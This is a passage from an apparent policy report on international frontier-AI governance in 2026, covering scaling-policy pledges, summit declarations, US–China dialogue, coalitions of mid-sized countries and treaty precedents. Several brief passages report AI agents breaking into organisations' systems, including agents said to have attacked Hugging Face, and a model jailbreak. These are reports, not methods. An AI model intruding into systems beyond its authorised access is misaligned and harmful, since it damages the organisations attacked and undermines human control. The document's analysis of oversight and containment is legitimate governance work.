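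Anthropic had gone furthest in the other direction, describing its Responsible Scaling Policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. On 24 February 2026 it replaced the policy with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) and dropped the pledge. It kept its existing protections and promised detailed risk reports every three to six months, but turned several stricter measures into recommendations for the whole industry.

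Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives competition as the reason, arguing that if one developer paused while others carried on, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace. Holden Karnofsky, who led the policy's rewrite, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had always been able to revise its policy and had said it might do so if rivals made no similar commitments. A commenter on the LessWrong copy replied that a company hasn't committed to anything if it can change the commitment at any time.

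Williams and Freund disliked the change at first, but came to prefer it to keeping a promise to pause that they had already doubted Anthropic would honour. They also worry that other companies will weaken their promises without offering more transparency in return. By July, the Future of Life Institute had reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally.

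It is hard to say whether Anthropic broke the commitment it made to governments in Seoul. The commitment made no exception for competition, but it allowed companies to change their approach if they gave public reasons, which Anthropic did at length. No one was responsible for deciding which provision took precedence.

Part of the pledge remains in the EU's code, whose signatories, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, agree to proceed with a model only if they find its risks acceptable. The companies judge this themselves, using their own criteria, but the AI Office can now question their judgement. California's law doesn't require a pause. Under it, a developer that weakens its framework has 30 days to publish the new version with its reasons, and then has to follow only that version.

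Several developers now say they would support a pause if their rivals, including those in China, stopped at the same time under the same verifiable terms. According to the Future of Life Institute, these developers haven't said what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide. Governments had offered to work on the question of triggers when they promised shared thresholds in Seoul.

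### Who was in the room

In *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, Okolo and Raji (2026) object that a small group of rich countries dominates these forums. They use "Global Majority" to mean countries in Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and Oceania that have experienced economic marginalisation. They found a "glaring absence" of leadership from these countries in the early summits, and found that none had signed the Council of Europe's treaty as of July 2025. They argue that inviting a government to sign a finished text doesn't count as including it.

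Eleven countries from outside the Council of Europe took part in negotiating its AI treaty, according to Schwab and colleagues. Five were Latin American, but none were from Africa, South Asia or South-East Asia. Cameroon and Ghana joined the negotiating committee as observers in 2025, after the text was final.

This also limits what the texts can achieve. A Kenyan regulator has little reason to enforce a text written around Norway's concerns. Okolo and Raji point out that the African Union's AI strategy lists environmental damage, including the effect of data centres on water supplies, among its main risks, while the Seoul commitments leave it out.

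Some of these countries have set up their own forums. Rwanda hosted a summit in April 2025 that drew more than 2,000 delegates. Its declaration, endorsed by 49 of the African Union's 55 members, came with a proposal for a $60 billion African AI fund. Chile hosted ministers from Latin America and the Caribbean in 2023. These meetings let governments agree on their own priorities before larger meetings begin, but like richer countries' summits, they have mostly produced voluntary texts. India's turn as host and the UN Dialogue have since partly addressed the complaint about who gets to participate.

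Defenders of voluntary texts usually argue that these can become binding in practice. A practitioner quoted by Schwab and colleagues calls this "convergence through practice", in which companies' promises lead to shared tests and common standards that customers and courts eventually expect everyone to follow. The Seoul commitments support this view on publishing frameworks. Bengio welcomed the commitments in 2024 but warned that they would need formal regulation behind them, and publication became a duty only once legislators in California and Brussels acted. The promise to pause, which could make a company lose its place in the market, weakened while it went unenforced.

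## Can mid-sized countries influence the United States and China?

On 21 September 2026, as leaders gathered in New York for the UN General Assembly, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, published a call for international control of frontier AI. AI agents had broken into several organisations' systems that summer, and the heads of some American developers had just asked for a slower pace of development. *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026) reports that Støre recruited Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, by text message, and that Carney replied within ten minutes that Canada would join.

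### What the leaders asked for

The full text appears in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). It contains three demands:

- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation by qualified people with enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that every region has access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
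- UN members should build on existing mechanisms and explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross certain capability thresholds.

At launch the call had 22 signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission. They included Germany, Spain, Canada, Australia, the Netherlands, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The United States and China did not sign, nor did France, Britain, Japan, South Korea or India. A day later Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries.

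The leaders did not ask for a slowdown, and they left most of the difficult questions open. Hindustan Times (2026) points out that the call creates no agency, sets no thresholds and establishes no global testing regime. The meaning of "mandatory" is also unclear, because the leaders addressed that demand to companies, and only a legislature can make a test compulsory. Canada, Australia, Kenya and the Emirates all signed, but Schwab and colleagues found no law requiring such tests in any of them.

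Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). Stubb also prefers the IAEA model, within the UN. But he wants to keep other options open so that nobody rejects the idea just because the UN would run it, according to a Politico interview reported in DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale*.

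Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a campaign group in Berlin, thinks the leaders are wrong to focus on a global agreement. In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he says an agreement would take years, while the EU and the United States could use existing laws now, including those against computer intrusion, to hold developers liable. His point is strongest against the EU's signatories, who have a law to enforce, while Kenya and Norway have far fewer legal means.

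The most concrete result so far is a second text, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which came out of a remote meeting of governments and companies held by the French president, Emmanuel Macron, on 9 November. Six countries signed it: Canada, Bahrain, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that ten companies also signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Cohere, and that Google and Meta were among those that did not. The companies that signed agreed to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut systems down when they go wrong. Results that aren't sensitive would go into a public directory.

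The French presidency announced no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA complained that the text was weak on enforcement. Still, three large American companies (OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft) made promises to foreign governments in a text their own government had not signed.

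### Washington and Beijing talk to each other

President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States would oppose any "globalist scheme of control" over AI. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that international dialogue must not drift towards global governance, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). After President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington that week, Trump explained why he was keeping his distance from China too, saying, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other."

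The two presidents did set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other and a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due in November. The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI, while the Chinese government calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Neither government announced any limit on what its developers may build.

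China sounds more welcoming to the rest of the world. Its UN ambassador, Fu Cong, called for a global governance framework "at an early date", and in July China founded the World AI Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body. But it did not sign the Finnish–Norwegian call, and it can support UN talks without giving up much as long as they produce no limits. It also has reasons to avoid a slowdown. The Brussels Times opinion article *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* argues that Chinese models are catching up and that China is adding electricity supply much faster than the United States, so a pause now would stop China just as its advantages begin to matter.

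American policy has moved only slightly since the congressional elections of 3 November. A week after the vote, the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the United States and China to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release, which goes further than the exchange of views announced in September. He also warned against illusions about the two countries' differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He planned to advance the dialogue at a Trump–Xi meeting in Shenzhen, alongside the Asia-Pacific summit of 18 and 19 November, and observers expected another meeting in Miami in December.

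On 19 November the rule restricting Chinese companies' use of rented computing power abroad also took effect. The administration is therefore discussing risks with China while trying to slow China down, and is no closer to accepting a global institution. The elections could matter more if a president signed a formal treaty, because ratification needs the support of two thirds of the Senate.

A direct channel between the United States and China makes everyone safer if it prevents them from mistaking an AI accident for an attack. But other governments are not part of it and have no right to know what is said. They could try to influence the two powers by controlling access to their own markets, mediating between them, or preparing an agreement that both might accept after a crisis.

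### A coalition with conditions for market access

In the most ambitious version, coalition members would all pass the same rule, such as requiring independent testing before release, and keep out any model that did not meet it, regardless of what the developer's government thought of global governance.

The market has to be large enough, and that depends on the EU. By a rough count, the signatories and the rest of the EU together have an economy nearly as large as the American one, and the EU accounts for almost three quarters of that total. A realistic coalition would therefore be the EU's AI Act plus other countries with matching duties. Those countries would add customers, and perhaps testing staff from Canada, Australia and Singapore, but most of the coalition's power would come from the AI Act, which is already law.

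The members must also be willing to exclude a model that their own companies want. Even the European Commission has not yet excluded a leading American model. The members' rules must match too, as the earlier calculation of a developer's options showed.

American retaliation is the most serious danger to a coalition. Washington could threaten tariffs or, as with a joint model, offer one member an exemption in return for leaving. BetaKit reported that the adviser at the June discussion in Ottawa who expected nothing from a Canadian call for a pause saw a coalition as the way to gain bargaining power. A coalition can provide that only if its members stay in it. The fall from 20 countries in September to six in November isn't encouraging, although France may just have invited fewer governments.

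Mid-sized countries might find some support inside AI companies. An advocate at the Ottawa meeting said that people working on frontier models in California had asked middle powers to "step up to the plate" because they did not trust the American government to regulate. This account is anonymous and second-hand, and it doesn't show that their employers would agree.

Market access gives less influence over Chinese developers, even though they have foreign users. According to The Brussels Times article, American models' share of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, fell from about 70% to about 30% in a year as Chinese models took over the cheaper end of the market. But many of those models are open-weight, so a ban on selling them in Germany or Canada would cost their developers some revenue but give people there little protection, since they could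 still download the models.

### Brokers and inspectors

A go-between is useful when two rivals want an agreement but don't trust each other to keep it. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) argues that AI gives "technological swing states" a chance to play this role. These are countries with real technical ability that have kept some freedom to deal with both powers. The paper's cases are South Korea, Singapore and India.

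Tran notes that nobody, including the developer, can fully explain why a large model gives a particular answer. Developers also have commercial reasons to keep their methods secret, and governments have military ones. Regulators therefore check procedures through tests, audits, certificates and incident reports, much as drug regulators approve a medicine after trials without knowing exactly how it works. Whoever runs these checks gains authority. If the United States and China can't verify each other's claims, a state they both trust could do so for them.

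Tran describes three strategies for mid-sized countries. They can hedge, delaying commitments to keep access to both American and Chinese technology. They can align with one power on selected issues. Or they can translate between regulatory systems and help them converge, which Tran calls "normative intermediation". Only intermediation is likely to change what the United States or China does, while the other two strategies mostly protect a country's own freedom of action.

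For that to work, both powers must want a deal, accept the same go-between and give it enough access to check compliance. They have made no commitments to each other that need checking. The opacity that Tran sees as an opportunity would also make inspection harder, since a laboratory in Singapore could not be certain that its tests had revealed everything a model could do. An American developer would be reluctant to hand its newest model to testers from a country that also works closely with China. In September Washington held such models back even from Britain.

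Inspectors would find chips, power use and data centres easier to check than models. From 2007, Britain and Norway studied how inspectors from a country without nuclear weapons could confirm that another country had dismantled a warhead without learning how it was built. They designed equipment that would show only whether the measurements matched what the inspectors expected. An AI inspector might likewise need to confirm that a data centre was not training a banned model, without seeing its owner's trade secrets. No disarmament treaty has yet used the British–Norwegian research.

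British Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the UN General Assembly that Britain could be an "honest broker" for a single set of global principles and standards, and that frontier AI would be the main focus of its G20 presidency in 2027, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. The G20 suits this plan because the United States and China are both members. Støre hopes Britain will use the presidency to take up the Finnish–Norwegian call, since he considers the G7 and G20 more focused than the UN. But the G20 works by consensus, so even if Burnham puts AI on the agenda, Trump can still refuse the text.

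Britain did not sign the September call, and Chatham House found its absence noticeable. Burnham took part in Macron's meeting, but Britain was not among the six countries that signed in November. Staying out may help Burnham approach Trump as someone who hasn't already chosen a solution, but it won't make Britain look neutral to China. Britain is a close American ally, its testers depend on American consent, and on 15 November it signed the Pax Silica supply-chain declaration. Fu Cong had already criticised Pax Silica at the Security Council as one of the "exclusive small circles" that force countries to pick sides.

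The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), signed on 12 November, has the same limitation. The two governments agree to explore cooperation on computing infrastructure, research and international governance, and their testing bodies would share methods and knowledge about the risks of advanced models. Norway is one of the call's founders, while Britain has the best-funded public testers and is the next G20 host, so working together could help both countries prepare for 2027. But both are NATO members, and the statement also covers joint development of military AI. It creates no legal obligations and depends on "available resources".

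Britain is therefore better placed to mediate between the United States and its allies, or between governments and developers. Singapore would be a more natural place for Americans and Chinese to meet, as it showed when it brought scientists from both countries together in 2025. Its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, has since suggested a UN framework convention on AI safeguards, modelled on the approach to climate change. A framework convention would let states agree on general aims first and negotiate specific duties later.

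### Preparing texts for a crisis

The remaining approach assumes that neither power will accept controls until something frightens its leaders. They would then want an agreement within weeks, and would probably choose from existing drafts and institutions. Chatham House's proposals for cross-border response teams and neutral venues for emergency talks follow this reasoning. Mid-sized countries can do such work cheaply and without American permission.

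A crisis would have to be serious enough to change minds in Washington and Beijing but leave them time to negotiate. Both governments would also have to blame the technology more than each other. If an AI agent shut down a Chinese port, Beijing might suspect an American attack, and the two governments would need an agreed way of investigating the incident more urgently than a treaty. The prepared text would need enough detail for officials to use it immediately.

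The September call isn't detailed enough for that. It proposes meetings when models cross capability thresholds but names no threshold, and governments still haven't produced the thresholds they promised in Seoul in 2024. About 400 scientists from 34 countries were more specific in an open letter on 13 October, which proposed a body to set containment standards and keep a registry of serious incidents. They also wanted developers to cut frontier models off from outside networks at first. Their letter met objections too. The EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, had said the AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI, and the AI researcher Yann LeCun blamed the incidents mainly on engineering failures, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*.

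Carney has proposed a "technology stability" body to help set norms and constraints. The name recalls the Financial Stability Board, which he once chaired. G20 leaders created that board in 2009, after the financial crisis, by expanding a ten-year-old forum. It has no legal power over its members, but regulators use its standards. An AI version could begin with the existing network of testing institutes, and Britain's G20 presidency would be an obvious occasion to propose it.

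The events of 2026 partly tested this approach. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and by mid-November governments and companies had signed the Finnish–Norwegian call, the White House accord and the Paris Call. The response was quick, but none of these texts is binding.

A crisis can also make governments less willing to cooperate. After the reported Fable 5 jailbreak in June, the US government used its existing export-control law to cut off foreign users. It might use the law again after a worse incident, and allies with a carefully drafted treaty would have to persuade it that cooperation would protect Americans better.

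### A treaty written for two powers

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) offer a much more detailed draft in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that believes AI far more capable than humans could cause human extinction. Their treaty would stop progress towards such AI, possibly for decades. They acknowledge that the political will doesn't exist yet, but want the measures to be ready when leaders are prepared to act.

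The draft treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. Governments would track chips from the factory onwards, and any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a monitored facility. It would also restrict research that could lead to superintelligence or make cheating easier.

These limits would affect mid-sized countries even when their AI work is far below the frontier. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, by the usual rule of thumb. Switzerland's larger Apertus model, with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, would have needed about 6 × 10^24 operations, six times the proposed limit. The eight-chip server that would let a safety researcher study Mistral Large 4 has the computing power of about 20 H100s and could operate only under monitoring.

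The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council that governs the agreement. Scher and colleagues would keep the council small so that it could change the rules quickly, though they expect it might admit other states with "significant power or specific leverage" over AI. The Netherlands could qualify because of ASML's machines, and South Korea because of its memory chips. Norway and Finland organised the September call but have no comparable claim to a seat.

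But the United States and China could not sustain the treaty alone. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States stopped, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. Britain, France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates would therefore have to accept the limits too, and chip-making countries would have to share their production records. Scher and colleagues propose offering these countries security guarantees and access to AI infrastructure, and imposing sanctions if that fails.

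Mid-sized countries could make their cooperation conditional on terms such as a vote on changes to the thresholds, access to inspection reports and a fair share of the permitted computing power. They would have the best chance of getting these terms before the United States and China agree on a text, so they have good reason to draft them now.

### Landmines, ozone and nuclear inspections

The landmine ban is the best-known treaty that mid-sized countries made without the great powers. In October 1996, Canada invited governments to sign a ban within about a year. Negotiators finished the text in Oslo, and 122 countries signed it in Ottawa in December 1997. The United States, Russia and China never joined. Members have since destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and the legal trade has almost disappeared. The United States restricted its own use of these mines for years, though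 successive presidents have tightened and loosened the policy.

The landmine treaty supports the hope that a coalition can act quickly and change what outsiders consider acceptable. But its members had mines of their own to give up, so their promises saved lives even without American or Chinese signatures. Norway and Kenya have no frontier models to give up. Landmines were also a minor weapon for the great powers, whereas they see AI as central to their wealth and security.

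The treaty has also weakened. Finland, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland left it between December 2025 and February 2026 because they feared Russia, which was never bound by it. Finland, Estonia and Latvia signed the AI call a few months later. If an AI agreement left out a dangerous rival, its members might withdraw for the same reason.

The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which limited ozone-destroying chemicals, shows what a coalition can do with a great power on its side. Finland, Norway and Sweden pressed for controls in the early 1980s and joined forces with Canada, Switzerland and the United States. Governments agreed on a framework convention in 1985 and added firm limits two years later, after scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The protocol could take effect only once countries accounting for two thirds of world consumption of the chemicals had ratified it.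 Members restricted trade with non-members, and from 1990 a fund helped poorer countries with the cost of complying. China joined in 1991, and eventually every UN member did.

The protocol is good evidence for combining market access with help for those who join, and for Balakrishnan's idea of starting with a framework. But it offers little evidence that a coalition can overcome American opposition, because the United States was one of its leading supporters. Chemical companies could also sell substitutes for the banned products, whereas a frontier developer has nothing comparable to sell during a pause. Tran adds that AI is harder to govern because it is opaque, changes quickly, has uses in almost every sector and is mostly privately owned.

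The IAEA, which Støre and Stubb both have in mind, began as an American proposal in 1953 and opened in 1957 with the Soviet Union as a member. Smaller countries still had some influence on nuclear rules. Ireland began campaigning at the UN in 1958 against the spread of nuclear weapons, and its resolution passed unanimously in 1961. But the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which gave the agency most of its inspection work, was based on drafts that the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed between themselves.

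That treaty requires countries without nuclear weapons to accept inspections. The five recognised nuclear powers have voluntarily opened some civilian sites but do not allow inspections of their weapons. An AI agency on the same terms would inspect Mistral and Cohere but not OpenAI or DeepSeek, which is the opposite of what the September signatories need. Nuclear inspectors can also count physical material, and the IAEA treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, whereas a thief can copy a model's parameters without removing anything. Even physical inspections depend on a country's consent, as North Korea showed when it expelled the inspectors in 2002 and tested a weapon four years later.

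The agency's response to the Chernobyl accident is a more hopeful precedent. The reactor exploded in April 1986, and Soviet officials said nothing publicly until Swedish monitors had detected the radiation. By September, governments had adopted a treaty requiring early notice of nuclear accidents that could affect other countries. They moved this quickly partly because the IAEA had published voluntary guidelines the year before. The United States and the Soviet Union both signed on the first day. The treaty was easier to accept because it did not limit anyone's reactors. A similar treaty on AI would require the United States and China to warn other governments about incidents that they have already agreed to report to each other.
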